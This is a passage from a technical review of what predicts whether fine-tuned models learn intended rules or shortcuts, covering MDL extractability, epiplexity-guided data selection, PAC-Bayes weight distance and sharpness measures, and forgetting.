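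In the experiments, an intended feature always determines the label. A shortcut feature usually accompanies it, but sometimes occurs alone. For example, the intended feature might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut feature might be that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. If "wound" becomes "wounds", the sentence is ungrammatical and has only the shortcut feature, which makes it a counter-example to the shortcut.

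Lovering and colleagues measured relative extractability by the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{shortcut})}{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{intended})},$$

which is above 1 if the intended feature is easier to learn. Unlike Voita and Titov, they let training change all of the model's weights. Their MDL is therefore the cost of teaching the whole model to detect a feature.

They first tested a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut feature was the presence of a 2, which took about 400 bits to learn from 200,000 examples. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which took 290 bits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counter-examples to the shortcut. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, which took about 398,000 bits, the network kept using the shortcut even when counter-examples were common. That length exceeds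 the 200,000 bits needed to encode the labels at one bit each because networks trained on the first few blocks of examples were confidently wrong about the next ones.

The main experiments used English sentences generated from simple grammars. Five models learned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with 20 pairs of intended and shortcut features. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. The researchers then added counter-examples at shares from 0.1% to 50%, with three random seeds for each share. For every pair, they recorded the lowest share at which the model's score was almost perfect. They then calculated the rank correlation between that share and the measured lengths. A correlation of −1 with the ratio would mean that a more extractable intended feature always needed fewer counter-examples.

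| Model | Ratio of the two lengths | Length for the intended feature alone | Length for the shortcut alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

The ratio predicted how many counter-examples a model needed, but much less accurately for GPT-2 than for BERT. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the shortcut's length alone predicted this almost as well as the ratio, while the intended feature's length predicted very little. When the intended feature was clearly easier to extract, models learned to use it even without counter-examples in the training data.

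An ideal MDL learner would behave similarly. In a set of 2,000 sentences with 1% counter-examples, a rule based on the shortcut needs about 140 bits to record which sentences are exceptions. With 5%, it needs about 480 bits, which is enough to justify the intended rule even if that rule is longer.

This method cannot reveal an unknown shortcut, because measuring the two lengths requires labelled examples of each feature. In the English experiments, the researchers measured the intended feature's length by training the model to distinguish sentences with both features from counter-examples. The model learns the same distinction from the counter-examples in the fine-tuning data, so the measurement resembles a small trial of the fine-tuning it is meant to predict. The method can help a developer decide how many counter-examples to collect for a known shortcut.

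### Whether ease of learning causes the preference

Lovering and colleagues point out that their correlations don't show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) by changing how easy a feature was to extract while keeping its relationship to the label fixed. They trained small networks on artificial data with two features. One predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the other, the shortcut, did so at most 90% of the time. They made the shortcut's signal up to 64 times as strong as the other feature's.

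When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, networks preferred it even when it predicted the label less accurately than the other feature. An optimal classifier would not do this, because signal strength carries no information about the label. Nonlinear networks showed this bias, more so with more layers, but linear networks showed little of it. An image classifier similarly favoured a large object's colour over a small one's, even when the small object's colour predicted the label better.

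These experiments support the claim that ease of learning affects which rule a network learns, at least in small networks and image models. They also show that a rule's ease of learning is different from its length in a fixed code. Multiplying a signal by 64 barely changes the number of bits needed to write down a rule that uses it, but gradient descent learns the rule much faster. Prequential code length reflects this difference because it depends on how quickly training succeeds, so it may be a better predictor of which rule a network learns than the length of the finished rule.

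### Reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning instead. They used the smallest GPT-2, already trained to write film reviews, and reported similar results for a larger version. A feature of the prompt determined whether the model should continue the review in a positive or negative tone. A second model scored the tone of the continuation, and this score was the reward.

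In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the model had to write positively if the rating was above six. The intended feature was the rating, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of it. When training included no counter-examples to the shortcut, the average reward on prompts that separated the two features was higher in tasks where the intended feature was relatively easy to extract.

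The model needed no counter-examples for the easiest features, but counter-examples helped with the harder ones. The model earned a high reward on prompts with only the shortcut when counter-examples made up 1% of the training prompts in one task, 5% in a second and 50% in a third. This order matches the relative extractability of the intended features.

The 50% result is weaker evidence than the other two. The intended feature in that task depended on the number of spaces in the prompt. If half the prompts are counter-examples, a quarter have both features, and a quarter have neither, then a negative continuation is right for three-quarters of the prompts. A model that always writes negatively would earn a high reward on the counter-examples without having learned the intended feature. Cruz and colleagues suggest this may have happened, because the reward on prompts with both features dropped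 sharply.

Results were also mixed on prompts with only the intended feature, a combination that never appeared in training. More counter-examples improved the reward on these prompts in the rating task, but not consistently in the other tasks. The model may have learned to ignore the shortcut without learning the intended rule. It could have done this by learning a separate response to each of the three combinations it had seen, which would not have taught it how to respond to the fourth.

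Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, because they judged that training had failed. This is reasonable for studying successful fine-tuning, but it excludes failures that a developer would want to predict. Each task also had only one intended feature and one shortcut, whereas real fine-tuning data may contain thousands of candidate features.

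### Larger models

The closest follow-up on larger models is *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), which covers base and post-trained models with 2 to 27 billion weights. It measures how well a linear probe can read a relation between subjects and answers before fine-tuning, then how well the fine-tuned model generalises on that relation. The correlation between the two was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model, and no model's 95% confidence interval extended below 0.72.

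A model's recall of a relation might explain both measurements, but the correlation remained when the researchers controlled for it. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also matched the probe's predictions more closely than what the base model could recall. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between scores, because it suggests that fine-tuning builds on the same structure that the probe reads. The study supports the general idea that a base model's representations shape what it learns from fine-tuning, but it does not test the MDL ratio, because it measured linear readability rather than code length and did not test an intended feature against a shortcut.

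Larger models still learn incidental patterns. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports tests of Tülu 3, a family of open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same examples. The models had learned to answer more briefly in Malay and Indonesian, and to leave out an introductory sentence when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". All three had clearly learned such patterns, though the smallest followed them most consistently. The tests did not measure extractability, so we don't know whether it could have predicted which patterns the models would learn.

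### Easy examples and hard ones

Description length can also apply to a single example. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on increasing amounts of data and averaged the probability the models gave to each example's correct answer. An example is easy by this measure if models get it right after little training. The researchers then fine-tuned or prompted Llama-2-70B and other models with only easy examples and tested them on hard ones.

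They compared the results with no training and with training on hard examples:

$$\text{share of the gap recovered}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Untrained}}.$$

All three terms are scores on hard test questions. If an untrained model gets 50%, one taught with hard examples 60% and one taught with easy examples 58%, then the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%, whether they defined difficulty by code length or by human measures such as school grade. They attribute this to easy examples bringing out knowledge the base model already has. So a low number of bits per training example does not mean that a model will fail on harder questions.

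### How much structure is in the training data

A base model must acquire those abilities somewhere. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much reusable structure a dataset can give to a model with limited computing power. They call it epiplexity. Let $P$ be a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset $X$ and finishes within a time limit $T$, and let $|P|$ be its length in bits. The best program minimises the total description length:

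$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

Epiplexity is the length of this program, $|P^*|$. The second term, evaluated for the same program, measures the randomness that remains. A sentence repeated endlessly has low epiplexity because a very short program predicts the repetitions. A list of random digits also has low epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a short one that treats all digits as equally likely. Data with many learnable regularities need a longer program, so their epiplexity is higher.

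Finzi and colleagues illustrate the three cases with cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 steps. One rule produced a simple periodic pattern that the models learned at once. Another produced output that looked random, and the models learned nothing. Under a third rule, small structures moved and collided, and the models kept improving throughout training. Only the third had high epiplexity, although all three rules are equally short. This is possible because of the time limit. A program that ran the rule exactly would be short but too slow, so a faster model has to learn how the moving structures behave instead.

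Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from a training run. The simpler estimate is the prequential length of the training data minus the length of the same data under the final model, which is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Donoway and colleagues use almost the same measure for fine-tuning, called excess description length, but take the final loss from fresh examples. Researchers estimating epiplexity also look for the model size and training time that together give the shortest total description within the computing budget.

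The estimate subtracts one upper limit from another, so it isn't a rigorous limit on the length of the best program. Requential coding, which encodes a student model trained on a teacher model's synthetic text, gives an actual code for the student but takes two to ten times as long. In tests by Finzi and colleagues, the simpler estimate was usually several times larger, but the two methods ranked similar datasets in much the same way.

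Finzi and colleagues tested whether epiplexity predicts performance on new tasks by training models on chess games written in two ways. One version listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Both contain the same information, but working backwards from a position to the moves is harder, and the position-first version had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on either version solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the position-first version were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

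Using the same games makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't isolate epiplexity, because the formats also differ in how they use the position. A model given the position first must use it to predict the moves, while a model given the moves first only has to write the position down. Judging which side is ahead also starts from a written position, so the position-first format may have been better practice for that task.

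### A test on five kinds of text

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of text by training a separate model with 124 million weights on each of the five largest parts of The Pile, a public collection of training text. These parts were web pages, Wikipedia, medical papers, scientific preprints and computer code. They trained each model on 15 billion tokens, estimated epiplexity from the area under its loss curve, and tested it on seven tasks without further training.

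Epiplexity correlated with average accuracy at 0.88 (p = 0.05). Web pages had the highest values of both, and preprints and code had the lowest. The size of the models' weights, measured by their norm, correlated with accuracy at only 0.01. Su and colleagues conclude that epiplexity measures something about the data that the size of the weights does not.

But each correlation is based on only five points. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.01 to 0.99, which just includes zero. The interval for the weight norm runs from −0.88 to 0.88, so that relationship could still be strong in either direction. The rankings by epiplexity and by accuracy differ only by a swap of two neighbours, but a random ordering of five items would agree at least that well in 5 of 120 cases. Su and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

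Another, simpler explanation is that web pages resemble the test tasks more than computer code does. Most of the seven tasks ask about everyday situations or school science in ordinary English, so web pages would probably help more even if both had the same epiplexity. A fairer test would include tasks for which code or scientific papers are more relevant training data, and check whether web text still helps more.

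### Choosing and generating text by epiplexity

Experiments that deliberately increase epiplexity provide better evidence. Su and colleagues built a program called EpiSelect that changes the mixture of training text as a model learns. It fits a curve to the loss on each kind of text. In the simplest case, the loss after $n$ tokens is

$$L(n)=\epsilon+\beta n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the lowest loss the model can reach and $\alpha$ controls how fast it gets there. One more token lowers the current loss slightly, which adds a thin strip of width $n$ to the area above it. The area therefore grows at the rate

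$$-n\,\frac{dL}{dn}=\alpha\beta n^{-\alpha}=\alpha\,(L(n)-\epsilon).$$

EpiSelect gives more weight to text for which this value is high, meaning that the model still has much to learn from it and is learning quickly. It gives little weight to text the model has already learned or to noise, on which the loss hardly falls. The full version also accounts for how learning from one kind of text affects the others.

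The researchers trained models on 30 kinds of text, with three seeds for each method, and tested them on ten tasks. They compared EpiSelect with sampling each kind of text in proportion to how much of it was available, and with an earlier selection method called ADO.

| Model size | Proportional sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

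EpiSelect improved average accuracy by about one percentage point over proportional sampling. Its advantage over ADO was negligible for the small model and half a point for the larger one, where accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between seeds of each method. ADO also favours text on which the loss is falling quickly, so a small difference is unsurprising. The results suggest that choosing text by how much a model is learning from it is useful, but they don't show that the total number of bits absorbed is the reason.

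In the experiment most relevant to fine-tuning, Su and colleagues had one copy of GPT-2 generate text and trained a second copy, the learner, on it. They rewarded the first copy when a new batch lowered the learner's loss on the text generated so far. They then fine-tuned the learner on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection that includes MNLI. Its average score was 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2.

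Most of this 2.8-point gain was unrelated to the reward. A learner trained on text from an unchanged copy of GPT-2 scored 76.0, a gain of 2.1 points. A single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, contributed about 2.2 of the 2.8 points, and the original model's results on it varied widely between seeds. The MNLI score barely changed, from 81.6 to 81.5. Su and colleagues call the GLUE results preliminary because the differences between kinds of generated text are small compared with the variation between seeds.

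GLUE's test examples mostly come from the same sources as its fine-tuning examples. The experiment therefore measures whether extra training makes GPT-2 a better starting point for new tasks, not whether a model fine-tuned on MNLI would avoid the word-overlap shortcut on HANS.

### Structure that is irrelevant to the task

Epiplexity counts all the structure a model absorbs, whether or not it is relevant to a given task. Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value therefore doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) presents a constructed case in which a related measure gives the wrong ranking.

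Each sequence in Li's data had a long background section followed by six tokens that could indicate a label. In dataset A, the background had a rich, repetitive structure, but only 10% of the endings indicated the label. Dataset B had a simpler background, and 95% of its endings indicated the label. Li trained a small transformer on each dataset, froze it, and trained a probe to predict the label. The test sequences had altered backgrounds but used the same rule for the label.

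A scored higher than B on the measure of structure with all three seeds. But the probe was 25 and 47 percentage points more accurate with the model trained on B in two of the seeds, and almost equally accurate with both models in the third. When Li made the endings equally informative in both datasets, the difference in accuracy nearly disappeared, but A still scored higher on the measure of structure.

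This doesn't refute Su and colleagues' results, because Li measured structure by the lowest loss each model reached rather than by the area under the loss curve. Low loss shows that data are predictable, but a model may have learned very little to predict them. Epiplexity still has the same underlying problem, because a model could absorb a million bits about page layouts, none of which would help it decide whether one sentence implies another.

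### Why fewer bits help in one test and more in the other

Lovering and colleagues found that a model is more likely to adopt a rule if the rule takes fewer bits to learn. Su and colleagues found that models did better on new tasks if they had absorbed more bits from their training data. These findings are compatible because Lovering and colleagues compared rules that fit the same data, while Su and colleagues compared datasets.

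Suppose the best model of one dataset takes 1,000 bits to describe and the best model of another takes a million. An MDL learner prefers shorter descriptions, so on the second dataset it will still reject a two-million-bit model that predicts no better. But it learns far more from the second dataset, because no thousand-bit model describes that dataset well. Comparing the epiplexity of datasets means finding the program that gives each dataset its shortest total description, then comparing the lengths of those programs. Finzi and colleagues describe this as the dual of MDL, which chooses a model for fixed data, whereas epiplexity helps to choose data for a fixed amount of computation.

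Bits absorbed in pretraining may also reduce the number needed in fine-tuning. If a base model has already learned to distinguish subjects from objects, fine-tuning can teach it to use that distinction with a few examples. Finzi and colleagues contrast epiplexity with surplus description length, an earlier measure that compares pretrained representations by how many bits it takes to learn a new task from them, with fewer being better. High epiplexity in pretraining could therefore accompany low surplus description length in fine-tuning. A direct test would measure both in the same models and check whether data with higher epiplexity make intended features easier to extract relative to shortcuts.

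For the same reason, the number of bits added by fine-tuning is hard to interpret when models are fine-tuned on different data. Adding sentence pairs to MNLI that contradict the word-overlap rule would probably increase this number, and would also make the model more likely to learn the correct rule. Adding pairs written by one crowdworker with recognisable habits could increase it just as much, but the extra bits might encode those habits instead.

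## Do weight norms and flatness predict behaviour on new kinds of data?

A fine-tuned model's distance from its base weights and the flatness of the loss around it are both easy to measure. Both appear in PAC-Bayes bounds, which is one reason to expect them to predict generalisation. The bounds cover only the training distribution, but an informal argument extends the idea to new data. It holds that a change in the data shifts the loss surface slightly, so a model in the middle of a wide, flat region should still have a low loss. Experiments on fine-tuned BERT and on image models give this argument little support, and in several of them the flatter models did worse on unfamiliar data. Keeping a model close to its base weights during training has a better record, but that record does not extend to using the distance to rank models after training.

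### How distance and flatness enter the bound

Let $w_0$ be the base weights, $w$ the fine-tuned weights and $d$ the number of weights. For the prior $P$, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of $w_0$. For the posterior $Q$, add the same kind of noise to $w$. At any weight setting $v$, the two densities then satisfy

$$\ln\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}=\frac{\|v-w_0\|^2-\|v-w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

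The KL divergence is the average of this expression over settings drawn from the posterior. The noise adds $d\sigma^2$ to the mean of both squared distances, so it cancels and leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The looser version of the Seeger–Langford bound limits the generalisation gap to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

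With 10,000 training examples, $\delta=0.05$ and a model that moved a distance of 1, noise of $\sigma=0.01$ gives a divergence of 5,000 and a gap of about 0.50. Doubling the noise to $\sigma=0.02$ reduces the divergence to 1,250 and the gap to about 0.25, which is about as much as halving the distance would.

Flatness matters because the bound covers models drawn from the posterior, so the training error includes the effect of the noise. Suppose two models both moved a distance of 1. The flatter one has a training error of 3% at $\sigma=0.01$ and 5% at $\sigma=0.02$, which gives bounds of 53% and 30%. The sharper one has training errors of 5% and 40% at the same values, which gives bounds of 55% and 65%. The larger $\sigma$ therefore lowers the bound only for the flatter model. The user must fix $\sigma$ before seeing the sample, or add a small term to the bound for choosing among several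 values listed in advance.

This is a strict flatness requirement for a large network. The noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, which for BERT's 110 million weights is about 105 at $\sigma=0.01$. If fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of 1, the model would have to keep working under noise about 100 times as large as that change.

### One model, many values of sharpness

Researchers measure sharpness in two main ways. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in training loss under random noise, as in the bound. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a given radius:

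$$S_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\rho^2I)}\left[L(w+u)\right]-L(w),\qquad S_{\max}=\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}L(w+u)-L(w).$$

Near a minimum, the first is about $\rho^2/2$ times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and the second is about $\rho^2/2$ times the largest curvature.

Weight norms and flatness both depend on how the weights represent the model. A LoRA adaptor adds a product $BA$ to a weight matrix, so multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the model unchanged. If the two factors are single numbers, $b$ and $a$, the loss might be $(ba-1)^2$. At $b=a=1$ the loss is zero, the squared factors sum to 2, and the curvatures along $b$ and $a$ sum to 4. At $b=10$ and $a=0.1$ the loss is still zero, but the squared factors sum to about 100 and the curvatures to about 200. By these measures, the second adaptor has about fifty times the squared norm and sharpness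 of the first, although the two models give identical answers.

Measuring the product $BA$ instead of its factors fixes the problem for the norm. For sharpness, Kwon and colleagues (2021) proposed adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues show in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) that such rescaling does not change this measure. In the example, multiplying each curvature by the square of its weight and adding the results gives $b^2\cdot2a^2+a^2\cdot2b^2=4(ab)^2$, which equals 4 for both versions of the adaptor.

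da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that rescaling is only one case of a wider symmetry. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BA=(BM^{-1})(MA),$$

so one can also mix the columns of $B$ if one mixes the rows of $A$ to match. Adaptive sharpness does not correct for this. It never perturbs a weight that is exactly zero, for example, but mixing can turn that zero into a larger number without changing the model. The query and key matrices in a transformer's attention layers have the same symmetry, as do the value and output matrices. In a standard single-head layer, this makes half of the parameters redundant. The distance from the base weights has the same flaw, since part of it may lie in directions that leave the model's behaviour as it was.

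As an alternative, da Silva and colleagues define geodesic sharpness, which treats all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measures how much the loss rises along curved paths to different models.

Sharpness also depends on the model's confidence. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a positive constant leaves its chosen labels unchanged but alters the loss and therefore the sharpness. Some studies divide the scores by their standard deviation before measuring sharpness, a step called normalisation below.

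### Large comparisons on familiar data

In a large comparison of convolutional networks, Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness measures were among the most successful predictors of generalisation. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues criticised the comparison's protocol because averages can hide failures, and proposed judging measures by how robustly they work across different training conditions. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that most of the evidence for sharpness came from small image datasets.

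Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) tested 28 metrics on language models in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*. The models were 360 transformers that they trained for translation under varied settings, and 51 pretrained models from eight families, including BERT and GPT-2. Metrics from PAC-Bayes theory predicted the generalisation gap well, but none of them predicted the test error satisfactorily.

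Models can rank in opposite orders by generalisation gap (test error minus training error) and by test error. A model with 2% training error and 12% test error has a gap of ten percentage points, while one with 15% and 18% has a gap of only three but makes more mistakes on the test set. Image classifiers often reach almost zero training error, so their gap and test error are nearly the same. Language models usually don't, and Yang and colleagues found that a metric that ranks them correctly by gap often ranks them in the wrong order by test error.

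Their most successful metrics describe how the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are distributed for each weight matrix $W$, instead of the matrix's norm. They fitted a curve to the distribution of the large eigenvalues, and how quickly that curve falls off predicted model quality better than norms did. The epiplexity study's near-zero correlation between weight norms and accuracy suggests that norms are weak predictors, although it comes from only five models.

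### The BERT copies

The 100 BERT copies fine-tuned on MNLI are a good test of sharpness under a change of distribution because they differ only in their random seeds but behave very differently on HANS. Andriushchenko and colleagues randomly chose 50 copies, measured their adaptive sharpness on MNLI training data, and computed Kendall's coefficient between sharpness and test error. A positive value means flatter copies made fewer mistakes.

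For worst-case sharpness at the smallest radius, the coefficient did not exceed 0.04 on MNLI or on any of the three HANS categories. The categories correspond to the word-overlap shortcut and its two narrower versions. In one of these, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence), and in the other it is a complete phrase from the premise (constituent). The full results cover three radii for each type of sharpness:

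| Type of adaptive sharpness | MNLI | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, normalised | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 to −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.17 |
| Worst-case, not normalised | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.24 to −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.07 |
| Average-case, normalised | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.48 to −0.29 | −0.28 to −0.27 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| Average-case, not normalised | −0.34 to 0.04 | −0.58 to −0.16 | −0.39 to −0.09 | 0.05 to 0.16 |

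If sharpness and error were unrelated, the coefficient for 50 models would fall between about −0.19 and 0.19 in 95% of cases. Most of the worst-case results lie in that range, so they are consistent with no relationship. Some of the average-case results are well outside it, but in the wrong direction. A coefficient of −0.58 means that the sharper of two copies made fewer word-overlap errors in 79% of pairs. Using that measure to pick the flattest copy would probably have selected one that relied heavily on the shortcut.

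Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude only that sharpness does not distinguish the copies, with a weak negative correlation in some cases. The value of −0.58 is the most extreme of 48, so it probably overstates the true relationship. But all 12 coefficients for word overlap and all 12 for subsequences are negative, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the strongest of them. Testing the 50 copies they left out could show whether the reversed relationship is real. Even if it is, the correlation with average-case sharpness is positive on the constituent category, so neither choosing the flattest copy nor choosing the sharpest would work for all of HANS.

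The wider symmetry explains part of the failure on MNLI itself. da Silva and colleagues measured 35 of the same copies and found that adaptive sharpness had a correlation coefficient of 0.06 with the generalisation gap. Two versions of geodesic sharpness reached 0.28 and 0.38, and flatter copies had smaller gaps. This is a real improvement, but the copies' gaps differed by well under one percentage point, and the researchers did not test the measure on HANS.

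On an image task, geodesic sharpness gave coefficients of about −0.7, meaning that sharper models had smaller gaps. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limited use for prediction until someone explains why the sign changes. A developer with a new task would not know whether to prefer a flat model or a sharp one.

### Flatness as a trace of the learning rate

Those image models were versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with captions, which other researchers had fine-tuned 71 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen training settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these models and the original CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on several altered test sets. At the middle radius, worst-case sharpness without normalisation had a coefficient of 0.20 with error on ImageNet, compared with −0.18 on sketches, −0.51 on art and other renditions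 of the same objects, and −0.58 on photographs that classifiers find especially hard. Flatter models were slightly better on ImageNet and clearly worse on two of these three unfamiliar sets.

The researchers attribute this to the learning rate, which sets how large a step training takes each time it updates the weights. Models trained with higher learning rates tended to be flatter, but they also changed more of the features that CLIP had learned from a much larger and more varied dataset. Those features had made CLIP robust to sketches and paintings. Flatness may therefore only be a sign of a high learning rate here, not a cause of the lost robustness.

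Networks that start from random weights have no good features to lose, and a high learning rate often helps them. The same association between high learning rates and flatness then makes flatness look beneficial. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks on small images and found a strong positive correlation between sharpness and error within groups that shared the same data augmentation. Across all groups, the correlation coefficient was 0.30 with normalisation and −0.36 without it.

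Such technical choices can have an even larger effect. For 56 image transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, average-case sharpness had a correlation coefficient of 0.46 with test error when the researchers normalised the scores, and −0.55 when they did not. The models, the radius and the test images were the same. Because sharpness has so many definitions, it is easy to find one that fits a given set of results after the fact.

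Andriushchenko and colleagues use a very simple network to argue that no definition can be right for every dataset. The network multiplies pairs of weights to get the coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ of a linear rule. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness at a minimum equals the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the size of the largest. Suppose two rules fit the training data equally well:

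| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The first rule is flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The first is more likely to be right if only a few inputs matter, and the second is more likely to be right if all of them matter a little. Choosing a measure of sharpness therefore involves an assumption about the world, as choosing a description language does.

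### Where flatness did go with better performance

Some studies report that, as expected, accuracy on unfamiliar data is higher where the loss is flatter. Bassi, Ataman and Cho (2024), in *Generalization Measures for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned multilingual models on the English part of a translated version of MNLI and tested them on 14 other languages. The ordinary correlation between sharpness and accuracy ranged from −0.41 to −0.85, depending on the model and the training method. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, it ranged from −0.29 to −0.71.

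They began with a measure that Jiang and colleagues had used, which simplifies to

$$\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{4\alpha^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest perturbation that keeps the loss low. This has the same form as the Gaussian divergence, with $\alpha$ in place of $\sigma$. But the search for $\alpha$ often stopped at one end of its range, so they switched to the difference in loss between the trained weights and a nearby point.

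These correlations appear to be across languages for a given model, not across models. A model has a single set of weights, so its sharpness can differ between languages only if the researchers compute the loss on examples in each language. That requires labelled examples, which a developer could use to measure accuracy directly. The result shows that a model's loss tends to be flatter on languages it handles well, but not that flatness on English data predicts which of two models will do better in Swahili.

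Stronger support comes from outside language models. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) covers detectors of synthetic speech, some of them trained with a method designed to find flat regions. Flatter detectors made fewer errors, with moderate to strong correlations on five of six unfamiliar datasets. So flatness can be a useful sign for some tasks and training methods, but we can't assume it will be useful for a new one.

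### Staying close to the base model

The CLIP results suggest that small changes to a base model help preserve its abilities. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks that the fine-tuning data do not cover, which researchers call forgetting. Those tasks are outside the training distribution, so forgetting is also a failure under shift. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

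When a quadratic curve was fitted to forgetting for each candidate measure, the sum of the absolute weight changes explained 34% of the variation, and two other measures of weight change explained 58% each. The best predictor was the divergence between the outputs of the base and fine-tuned networks on the new task's images, which explained 96%. Unlike the PAC-Bayes divergence, it depends only on the networks' outputs, so rescaling the weights without changing those outputs cannot affect it.

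The number of weights that change is an even less reliable measure. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning alters only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a 16-bit number format in which very small updates are lost to rounding. Training with 32-bit numbers gave the same performance, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

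The researchers also manipulated the output divergence directly. In the digit task, any even digit is a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels are correct. When they chose the correct labels that required the least change from the base network's outputs, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning otherwise caused less.

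The evidence is weaker for language models. For Qwen2.5 with three billion weights, the fit for output divergence explained 71% of the variation, but Shenfeld and colleagues report no comparable figure for weight distance. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between output divergence and forgetting across all models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation for models trained on one dataset and often a negative one for another, but it has only six results per model and task.

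Staying close to the base model works more consistently as a training method. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes LoRA training that adds a small penalty for diverging from the base model's outputs and mixes in text similar to the base model's original training data. The combination reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task as well as with standard training. The penalty alone also helped substantially.

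*RAFT* (2026) compares its proposed training method with standard fine-tuning on SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. The proposed method moved the weights 12.6% less, and the model kept more of its general abilities. But the method also changed the training data and the objective, so the smaller weight distance may be a by-product of whatever preserved those abilities.

### Why a small move can help when its size predicts little

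An artificial example shows how both findings can be true. A classifier has two features, one for grammar and one for word overlap, and each is $+1$ if it suggests entailment and $-1$ if it does not. The classifier's score is the sum of the two features weighted by $w_1$ and $w_2$, which start at zero. Both features equal the target score on all the training data, so any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fit perfectly.

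The solutions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both a distance of 1 from the start. On sentences where the features disagree, the first solution is always right and the second is always wrong. The closest solution, $(0.5,0.5)$, is 0.71 from the start. It gives those sentences a score of zero, so it does no better than chance on them.

Now suppose the base model represents one feature three times as strongly as the other:

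| Stronger feature | Closest solution | Distance moved | Score for an entailment when overlap disagrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | Wrong |
| Grammar | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | Right |

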